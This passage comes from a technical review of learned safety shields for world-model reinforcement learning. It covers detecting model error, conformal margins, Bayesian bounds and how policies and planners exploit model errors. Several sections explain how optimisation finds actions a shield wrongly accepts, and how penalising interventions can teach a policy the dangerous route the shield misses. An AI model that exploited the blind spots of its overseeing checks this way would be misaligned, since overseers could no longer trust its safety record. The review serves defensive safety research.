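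A second test added a round obstacle and trained both shields on 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones. Nakamura's filter misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions that faced the obstacle, Nakamura's backup policy kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe's did so 82% of the time. Over all the starting positions from which the car could avoid a collision, both succeeded about 97% of the time. With 500 random runs in the training data, the two shields classified states equally well. UNISafe therefore helps most when the training data leaves out the dangerous cases.

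Seo and colleagues helped UNISafe in this test by using the car's true position to switch off the penalty beyond the edge of the map, an area that was safe but unfamiliar. A shield that had only camera images couldn't do this.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In a harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. One task policy was trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating recorded demonstrations. "Unfinished" means the arm ran out of time without succeeding or failing.

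| Task policy and blocks | Failures, no shield | Failures, latent safety filter | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, no shield | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

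UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more and raised the share of successful attempts in every row. With the imitation policy, the ordinary latent safety filter was worse than no shield. One likely reason is that its backup policy had learned actions that the model wrongly predicted to be safe. UNISafe's main disadvantage is that it interrupts the task much more often than the ordinary filter. With the reinforcement-learning policy and standard blocks, it overrode about 38% of actions, compared with about 7% for the ordinary filter.

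Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This is the strongest result for treating unfamiliar transitions as violations, but the replays contained only actions known to be bad, so they don't show how often the shield would interfere with a good player.

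### Networks that agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The score was low across the whole map, with no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest.

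The networks probably agreed because the latent state and action they received were both familiar. In the training data, the car always moved at normal speed when it was at that position with that steering command, so all the networks predict normal speed. Disagreement between the networks can reveal that the model has too little data about a situation, but not that the data are out of date.

Disagreement may soon fall even when a rollout starts from an unfamiliar state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the recurrent state-space model used in Dreamer on four simulated bodies, including a walker and a hopper. They ran 50-step rollouts and compared the predicted body positions with those the same actions produced in the simulator. The error grew along the rollout, but disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting state was familiar, and started high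 but quickly fell to the same low level when it was unfamiliar.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor: rollouts drift back towards parts of the latent space where the model has a lot of data. Their evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots and is only suggestive, but they did measure the gap between error and disagreement. The model also consistently overestimated rewards. The study didn't measure constraint violations, but a similar drift in a shield trained mostly on safe runs would make dangerous actions look safe, and the ensemble would not flag them.

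The same gap can keep a planner from detecting an obstacle. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that a planner in a driving simulator avoided no obstacles unless it received their coordinates. Disagreement among the models in its ensemble indicated whether an obstacle was present about as well as chance.

Another possible warning sign is a safety value that keeps changing unexpectedly. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a shield called ACoFi that compares the value it assigned to an action with a new estimate made after the next observation. If the first value was too high, ACoFi becomes more cautious. It had fewer violations than a fixed threshold in the paper's two simulated driving tasks, but it also crashed on the slippery road. For several steps after the car entered the zone, ACoFi detected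 no error because the new estimates came from the same value function, which was trained on the same wrong rollouts and rated the car as getting safer.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Cao and Bansal's repair is to measure the world model's error directly. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$, and the encoder then infers a latent state $z_t$ from the new observation. The distance between them is the prediction error:

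$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$$

When the car enters the slippery zone, it travels further than predicted and this error jumps.

The shield turns recent errors into a margin by adaptive conformal inference, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. Split conformal calibration fixes the margin before deployment. The adaptive version keeps changing it. Say the designer accepts a miss, meaning an error larger than the margin, on a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. At step $t$, the margin is the value that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors stay below, and $\alpha_t$ changes as follows:

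$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With Cao and Bansal's settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each covered step raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Over $T$ steps, the updates add up to $\lambda$ times the difference between $T\alpha$ and the number of misses. This total can't grow large, because $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the margin is infinite, so a miss is impossible and $\alpha_t$ rises. At 1 or above, every step counts as a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Dividing by $T\lambda$ gives

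$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

The shield searches all latent states within the margin of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. If this worst case is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over. The shield caps the margin at a fixed radius $q_{\max}$, calibrated on held-out runs, because a very wide search would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. Each run starts with the margin at the cap, and the margin can shrink once the shield has observed small errors.

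On the slippery road, the margin widened soon after the car entered the zone, and the backup policy steered the car past the obstacle. The demonstration did not include failure rates over many runs.

### Results on robot arms

Cao and Bansal next tested a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had trained on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. In familiar conditions, the new shield had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then made the world model's time step twice or half as long as it should be, or fed it images that were two or four steps old. The new shield had the highest success rate in these conditions and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent safety filter.

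UNISafe had even fewer failures under these shifts, but the arm often stalled. UNISafe's disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, and the backup policy drove the arm into other unfamiliar states it couldn't recover from. The new shield also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the task policy hadn't learned to continue from where the backup policy left the arm. Both problems are examples of the shift that a shield's own interventions cause.

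The hardware task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of four shields ran on 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. A recorded failure counted as rescued if, with the shield, the tomato no longer landed outside the bin.

| Condition | What happened to the recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Same as training | All four shields rescued a significant number |
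| Sudden, forceful throw | The new shield and UNISafe rescued many, the other two few |
| Images 10 steps old | The best earlier shield rescued 50% fewer than the new one |

The old images are a hard test for UNISafe because they look familiar but no longer match what the arm is doing. With only 20 failures per condition, the 50% difference is at most 10 throws. Searching for the worst latent state raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

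### What the coverage theorem bounds

The cap on the margin weakens the guarantee, since an error larger than $q_{\max}$ is never covered. Cao and Bansal's theorem accounts for this with two more allowances. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds the capped margin is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

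In the tomato experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the other two allowances were 0.25 each. For a run of 10 seconds, or 150 steps, the theorem gives a 75% chance that at most 56% of the steps have an uncovered error. During the first two seconds the bound is above 100%, so it places no limit on the share of steps with uncovered errors.

The theorem bounds the long-run average rate of uncovered errors, not the probability of a violation. A run with one uncovered error in 150 steps easily satisfies it, even if that error makes the robot drop the tomato. Mootz and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal inference has this limit in general.

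A low miss rate isn't evidence of good predictions. A method that used an infinite margin on four of every five steps and an empty one on the fifth would have a miss rate of exactly 20%, however bad its model was.

Covering the error also doesn't make the safety value correct. A shield that learned its safety values from the model that overestimates the brakes may have the car's exact speed and position and still classify a state as safe when a violation is unavoidable.

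The calibration of $q_{\max}$ assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this assumption fails if the held-out runs contain no recovery actions, since the shield adds such actions itself. Changed dynamics can also break it. Cao and Bansal describe their shield as reactive and without formal safety guarantees, which seems right to me.

### When the error shows up too late

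A shield can learn from an error only after making it, which can be too late. When the model overestimates the car's brakes, it still predicts the car's motion correctly as long as the car holds its speed, so the observed error is zero. The first error appears when the shield finally makes the car brake, in the same step as the fall.

The observed errors came from the task policy's actions, but the shield needed error estimates for the backup policy's actions. Accurate predictions for the task policy are weak evidence that predictions for the backup policy will be accurate. A long stretch of small errors can even make the shield less safe, because it shrinks the margin just before a wide one is needed. Starting each run with the widest margin protects the first few steps, but not a car that meets ice after an hour on dry road.

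The slippery-road test was easier in this respect. The car's speed changed as soon as it entered the zone, whatever it was doing, and it still had room to steer away. If the zone had begun right next to the obstacle, the first large error could have come at the moment of collision.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard update for reacting to a near miss and a catastrophe in the same way, so that a system may get out of control faster than the margin can widen. In their version, a miss that coincides with a violation lowers $\alpha_t$ further, in proportion to the violation's severity. This bounds the average cost of violations over a long run as well as their frequency. Because the stronger correction comes only after a violation, the method suits systems that can return to safety,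 such as a room that gets too warm, but not the car on the cliff road.

Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adjusted margin over from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the shield for later ones. A designer could calibrate it deliberately by having the robot brake hard a few times on an empty road before it goes near the cliff. The weak brakes would then cause a prediction error while the robot still has room to stop.

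## Do policies and planners exploit the model's errors?

Suppose a planner submits 60 unsafe candidates to a shield that misses each unsafe action with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%.$$

The planner may then prefer that candidate to the safe ones, because dangerous actions, such as taking a short route through a hazard, often earn the most reward.

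The 45% figure is based on the simplifying assumption that the shield's errors on different candidates are independent. Similar candidates tend to share the same errors, so a real shield would usually miss none of them and occasionally miss a whole cluster. The figure is therefore too high for a single decision, but a policy that learns can return to the same blind spot repeatedly.

Model exploitation means that optimisation favours actions because the model is wrong about them. This can happen even if the model is unbiased. If 60 candidates are equally risky and the errors in their predicted risks follow a bell curve centred on zero, the one with the lowest predicted risk looks on average 2.3 standard deviations safer than it is. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that is well calibrated on average may still be poorly calibrated on the plans selected for execution.

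A shield can also exploit errors in its own checks. Latent shielding keeps trying actions after it rejects one, and an action with a 20% risk of violating a constraint can have a 38% chance of passing. If the shield tries five such actions, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%, even with a perfect world model.

### An agent that extinguished fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a small controller entirely inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The model had learned from recordings of random play. The controller's score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100.

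In some rollouts, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller's movements made it vanish. With the least random version of the model, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in simulation but only 193 in the real game, where random play survived for 210. A shield that used the same model to check this controller would have rejected almost none of its actions.

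Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the model's hidden memory as input, which made it easier for the controller to find ways to manipulate the simulation. Dreamer's policies also act on the model's latent state.

Making the model's predictions more random kept the controller from reliably exploiting the model's errors. At the best setting, the controller survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, its survival time in the real game fell to 753 steps. The score in the model fell steadily as randomness increased, so only tests in the real game could identify the best setting.

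### When does a model reverse a ranking?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under the real transitions $\mathcal{T}$, and $J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi)$ its expected reward in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi).$$

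In other words, $\pi$ is really better, but the model predicts that $\pi'$ is.

The main theorem shows that there are almost always two policies whose ranking in the model is the reverse of their ranking in reality. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every slight change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality, or when every policy has the same value in the model or in reality.

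The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in reality but lowers it in the model, the old and new versions form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two values always rise and fall together, and the proof shows that they therefore rank all policies identically.

The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't help. A finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that an imperfect model can avoid reversals either.

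However, the theorem says nothing about the size of the reversal or whether training will find it. The two policies may be almost equally good. A second theorem therefore counts only reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the one-step total variation error is at most $\delta$, there are none as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

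$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The Atari shield of Goodall and Belardinelli uses a discount factor of 0.997, for an effective horizon of 333 steps. At that horizon, the same tolerance would require a one-step error below 0.00001. An early error can affect the reward at every later step, so the largest possible reversal grows roughly with the square of the horizon, which is why the requirement is so strict.

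### From rewards to violations

Both theorems are about expected reward. To apply them to safety, we can replace the reward with a cost of 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step, and end the episode at that violation. The expected discounted cost is then a discounted probability of violation. This works only if the state determines whether a violation has occurred and the same correct labels apply in the model and in reality. The theorems also still require a finite state space, and most latent state spaces aren't finite.

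The first theorem implies that, under these assumptions, an imperfect model will nearly always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order of safety. But a shield compares a risk with a threshold, so a wrong ranking matters only if the model also puts the dangerous policy on the wrong side of that threshold.

The safe-horizon formula is stricter than necessary for this purpose, because a first violation can happen only once. By the simulation lemma, the predicted probability of a violation within $n$ steps is wrong by at most $n\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$ and the horizon is five steps. If the model predicts that one policy is more than 5 percentage points less likely than another to cause a violation, that policy can't actually be more than 5 points more likely to cause one.

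### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners that use published latent world models exploit the models' errors. One of these planners, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences and predicts the cost of each, which is how far the predicted outcome is from a goal image. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and samples new ones similar to those. It normally repeats this 30 times.

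Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door into another room. With the DINO-WM world model, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 iterations, the planner failed 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

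The tests covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In six of them, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems the planner had already solved. In the other seven, it failed on between 14% and 68%. The second planner, MPPI, averages its candidates and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success, planner alone | Success with round-trip check |
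|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On Wall with DINO-WM, the cause was an error in the published training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the model learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent. The planner then chose actions that were much too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 0.82. The problem had not shown up in the model's validation loss.

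The model's predictions barely helped identify the bad plans. Tian and colleagues measured how well various scores distinguished plans that had stopped working from those that still worked, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of several novelty detectors reached 0.63. These detectors flag unusual predicted states, but the search had already selected plans whose predicted outcome looked like an ordinary success.

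Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37% but made no difference on Cube, where the individual actions were ordinary and only their combination caused the model's errors.

These experiments measured whether plans reached their goals, not whether they were safe, so the loss rates don't measure how often violations were missed. The same effect probably applies to predicted violations, though, since they come from the same rollouts.

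### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states predicted to follow from them. A small network learns from real recordings to infer the actions that lead from one latent state to the next. The planner then applies this network to the predicted states and compares the inferred actions with the planned ones. The two don't match if, for example, the plan contains a huge movement but the predicted states show a modest one.

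The world models they studied predict one state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same state, so the network infers only the sum of the five actions. With $r(a)$ as the average squared mismatch, the planner minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a),$$

where $\hat c(a)$ is the original predicted cost, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the check.

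The check raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 without retraining the world model. Stopping the original search at its best iteration gave only 0.56. The improvement suggests that a repair doesn't have to identify each bad plan reliably, because a modest penalty can be enough to steer the search elsewhere.

But the planner now optimises against the check too. On Wall, doubling the number of iterations lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, possibly because the longer search had begun to exploit the check. The check brought no significant gain for planners that had lost few problems, and in one case success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

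A mismatch would be a good reason for a shield to reject a plan, but the check can't detect every problem. For example, if a pan looks the same hot or cold, a plan to leave it on the heat can agree perfectly with a prediction that omits its temperature.

### When the policy and the shield share a model

An exact shield's proof uses nothing about the agent, so no amount of optimisation can get around it. A learned shield is open to exploitation under these conditions:

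- It accepts some unsafe actions.
- The task policy or planner can propose them.
- They earn more than the safe alternatives.
- Training or search favours actions that the model rates well or the shield accepts.
- No feedback from reality corrects this in time.

A neural network shield almost certainly meets the first condition, and a flexible policy usually meets the second. Whether unsafe actions increase reward depends on the task. They often do in Safety Gym but rarely do in the Atari games.

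The fourth condition holds by design in approximate model-based shielding, because Goodall and Belardinelli train the task policy entirely on rollouts in the world model that the shield uses. If the car with overestimated brakes gets more reward the longer it holds its speed, training in the model teaches the policy to hold speed 4 even with 6 cells left, when the real car has to brake. The shield predicts with the same model, so it accepts the action and the car goes over the edge every time.

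A policy trained on a real road, with a penalty for falling, would have learned to start braking at 6 cells. The shield would still have its error, but training would not encourage the policy to propose the action that reveals it. Training the policy and the shield in one model turns an occasional error into a regular one. Wang and colleagues describe shared representations and data as a source of common-mode failure, in which one fault makes several components fail at once.

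During training, Goodall and Belardinelli's agent collects real experience with the shield on, and the world model is retrained on it. If the policy exploits an error in the model, the agent visits the states that reveal the error, and retraining can correct it. But the correction comes after the violation, and corrections stop if the designer freezes the model for deployment.

Learned estimates of future cost have a similar weakness even without a world model. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) links constraint violations to cost estimates that are too low, and reduces both by adding a cost based on a memory of past experience. The 2023 shield uses the smaller of two critics' values, which looks risky because it makes such underestimates more likely.

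### Penalising interventions

Some designs penalise the task policy each time the shield intervenes. The policy can avoid this penalty either by behaving safely or by committing violations that the shield does not detect.

Suppose a robot can choose between three routes, and a rejected route earns nothing and incurs the penalty:

| Route | Reward if accepted | Chance of rejection | Average return, penalty 10 | Average return, penalty 100 |
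|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unsafe, usually detected | 10 | 95% | −9.0 | −94.5 |
| Unsafe, usually missed | 8 | 2% | 7.6 | 5.8 |

Either penalty discourages the route that the shield detects, and the robot takes the dangerous route that the shield misses. A penalty above 142 would make the safe route best. But if the shield also had a 5% false-alarm rate on the safe route, increasing the penalty would only add to the dangerous route's advantage, because that route would trigger the shield less often than the safe one.

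A falling number of interventions may therefore mean either that the policy has become safer or that it has learned what the shield misses. Distinguishing the two requires counting violations independently of the shield.

The example assumes that a violation doesn't itself reduce the reward. If the robot trains on real experience and loses 50 points for a crash, it also learns to avoid the missed route. It doesn't learn this if it trains in a model that doesn't predict the crash.

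### Experiments on policies trained behind a shield

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a shield based on a learned world model is frozen, policies are trained against it for increasing lengths of time, and the change in its rate of missed violations is measured. Wang and colleagues likewise find few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans selected using its predictions. So the argument that policies will exploit learned shields rests mainly on theory and on the planning results.

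The closest experiment uses a learned safety critic instead of a world model. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a network that corrects unsafe actions, and trained task policies through it. In their simplest test, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward draws it towards positions 2 units away. Its acceleration is limited, so it must brake in time. The best return a safe policy can earn is about −219.4, so any higher return must come from violations.

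| Filter the policy trained through | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned filter, trained alongside the policy | −220.6 | 100% |
| Same learned filter, frozen, with a new policy | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| Learned filter with a quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Handwritten filter that ignores the acceleration limit | −187.5 | 0% |

The third row is encouraging because a new policy trained against a fixed learned filter found almost no way past it. In the same test on a Safety Gym task, 100% of runs were safe. However, these are small problems, and the filter's training data included many situations near the safety boundary.

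The last row resembles the car with overestimated brakes, since the filter assumes that the point can change speed instantly. The policy earned more reward than any safe policy could and was never safe. But this doesn't show that training against the filter caused the failure, because the filter might have been too weak to keep any reward-seeking policy safe. Testing this would require putting the same filter in front of a policy that had never trained with it. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison only for the good filter, where training the policy without it lowered safety from 100% to 97.5%.

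So there is a case for training a policy behind a shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy trained behind a correct filter can still reach the best safe performance. It also notes that policies unaware of their filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to competitive games. It defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. If both players use perfect filters, a strategy that can't be beaten in the filtered game can't be beaten by any safe strategy in the original game.

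Their experiments use a learned filter, which has no such guarantee. In simulated touchdown games between four-legged robots, their policies won more often than those of eight other methods. But the opponents came from those methods and had not trained specifically to find errors in the filter.

### Fresh data and pessimism

Real experience corrects the model errors that an agent exploits, but the agent may violate constraints while gathering it. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) ran a planner in 100 random gridworlds. In each of 30 rounds, the planner found the best policy that met a cost limit in the learned model, collected 500 real samples with that policy, and updated the model. The policies approached the best safe policy, but along the way they exceeded the cost limit in the real environment more often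 than those of any other version tested.

Their alternative is pessimism. It adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty to every predicted cost:

$$c(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a).$$

If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error for every state and action, any policy that meets the limit with the penalty included also meets it in reality. This guarantee still holds after optimisation because it covers all policies, including the one the planner selects. An error rate measured on typical actions is not guaranteed to hold for the selected policy.

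The theoretical penalty is too large to be practical. With 64 states, four actions and 99% confidence, the formula gives $u = 0.96$ after 100 visits to a state-action pair, close to 1, the maximum possible total variation distance. Ma and colleagues therefore adjust $\kappa$ during training, raising it when the real cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

With this adjustment, the agents violated no constraints in any of the 100 gridworlds. A simulated running robot broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes, but a racing car controlled from images skidded in about 93 of 200 episodes. Setting $\kappa$ too high stopped the agents from learning their tasks.

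*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, requiring the constraint to hold under the worst model consistent with the data. All these methods need a trustworthy measure of uncertainty. If the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, the penalty is too small, and optimisation will favour the places where this happens.

### Separate models and shorter searches

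Training the policy and the shield on different models would help if the models made different mistakes. Changing only the random starting weights probably doesn't make their mistakes different enough. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement between the published model and four retrained versions. This raised success from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. If the data contain a systematic error, every model trained on them can learn it. A shield with its own sensors or recordings, or with a few handwritten physical rules, would be more independent.

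Some of that independence is lost if the policy trains through the shield, because the policy is then optimised directly against the shield's mistakes. A designer could train the policy with one shield and test it with another.

Limiting the search reduces exploitation with little downside, and can be enough for ordinary tasks. The published Wall procedure stops the search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again if the first plan fails. Its success rate after two plans is 0.88. But a second attempt helps only if the first did no lasting damage.

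Another option is to shorten the rollouts a policy trains on. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies inside a model that generates video, where long rollouts sometimes show a success that would not happen in reality. WoVR starts rollouts near the critical moments of a task so that errors have less time to accumulate. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives unreliable rollouts less weight. After training this way, a policy succeeded on 63.7% of simulated manipulation tasks, 15 percentage points more than before and 2.8 more than with a version of WoVR. These figures measure task success, so the effect on safety is unknown.

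### Repairing the model with human judgements

People can often see that a simulation is wrong even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgements to correct a world model without collecting new demonstrations. A person sees two short simulated sequences and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which sequence solves a maze better might pick the one where the agent walks through a wall.

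Let $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to a sequence $\sigma$. Training adjusts the model so that

$$\Pr(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}}$$

matches the answers. Sequences that people find realistic become more probable in the model. RENEW asks mostly about situations where an ensemble disagrees, since a policy is most likely to find exploitable errors there.

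In mazes with 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of transitions the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were chosen at random. In a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, but random comparisons made it worse. Each comparison provides little information, however, so learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to do as well as learning from 1,000 recorded transitions.

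A program that knew the true dynamics gave all the answers in these experiments, so nobody yet knows how well the method works with people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not test whether a policy could still exploit the repaired model.

The main limitation for shields is that people notice only some kinds of error. They will spot a car that passes through a wall, but they probably won't spot one that stops in 2 cells when it should need 6, unless they know how quickly the car can brake.

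## Can a shield hedge across many possible world models?

Recordings of a car that rarely brakes fit strong and weak brakes about equally well, but a single world model trained on them represents only one of these possibilities. A Bayesian shield would keep many candidate models, assign each a probability, and reject an action if any sufficiently plausible model predicts too much harm.

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Each model $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$, and its posterior probability after seeing the data $D$ is proportional to the prior times the probability that the model gave to those data:

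$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D).$$

Suppose three models remain, and they disagree about a proposed action:

| Model | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to an average predicted harm of about 0.023. A shield with a 3% limit therefore accepts the action if it uses the average, but rejects it if it uses the worst case. The worst case is model B's 0.05 if the shield ignores models with a probability below 5%, and model C's 0.9 if the shield ignores only those below 1%.

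If the three probabilities are right, the average is the correct risk over many such decisions. But if C is the true model, the shield that uses the average has accepted an action that is 90% likely to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The other members can outvote that member, but the highest risk any member predicts can't be lower than the true risk.

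### Bounds for independent and dependent data

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The bound requires a countable set of distinct models, including the true one, which must have a positive prior probability. The shield uses the prediction of the model with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm (C in the table). After some finite number of observations, this prediction is never lower than the true risk.

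The proof relies on the true model having the highest posterior probability once there is enough data. Any model with a larger product must therefore predict more harm than the true model does.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. A shielded agent's data also aren't independent, because its observations depend on actions it chose in response to earlier observations.

The bound for dependent data uses a set of plausible models. The shield ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. In the table, $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps A and B, and $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps all three. Let $\tau^*$ be the true model and $x$ the situation together with the proposed action. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

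$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

at every time step and for every action.

This works because data generated by the true model rarely lower that model's posterior probability by much. The chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true model stays in the plausible set, and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true model's.

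Because the bound holds for every action, it remains valid however hard a planner searches, provided the shield computes the posterior exactly. A conformal margin covers typical cases but can fail on the ones an optimiser selects, as Thind and colleagues showed.

The cutoff $\alpha$ has to be very low. If the true model has a prior probability of 10% and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. With a million equally likely models, it must be below 0.00000005. The theorem also limits only the risk of each action, so the total risk can still build up over a long run.

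### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that are on, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about the average reward of a typical best arm, so pulling such an arm causes an explosion about half the time.

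There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the shield can compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each of several risk limits. They compared the two rules with a shield that used the average and one that knew the true list.

| Shield | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
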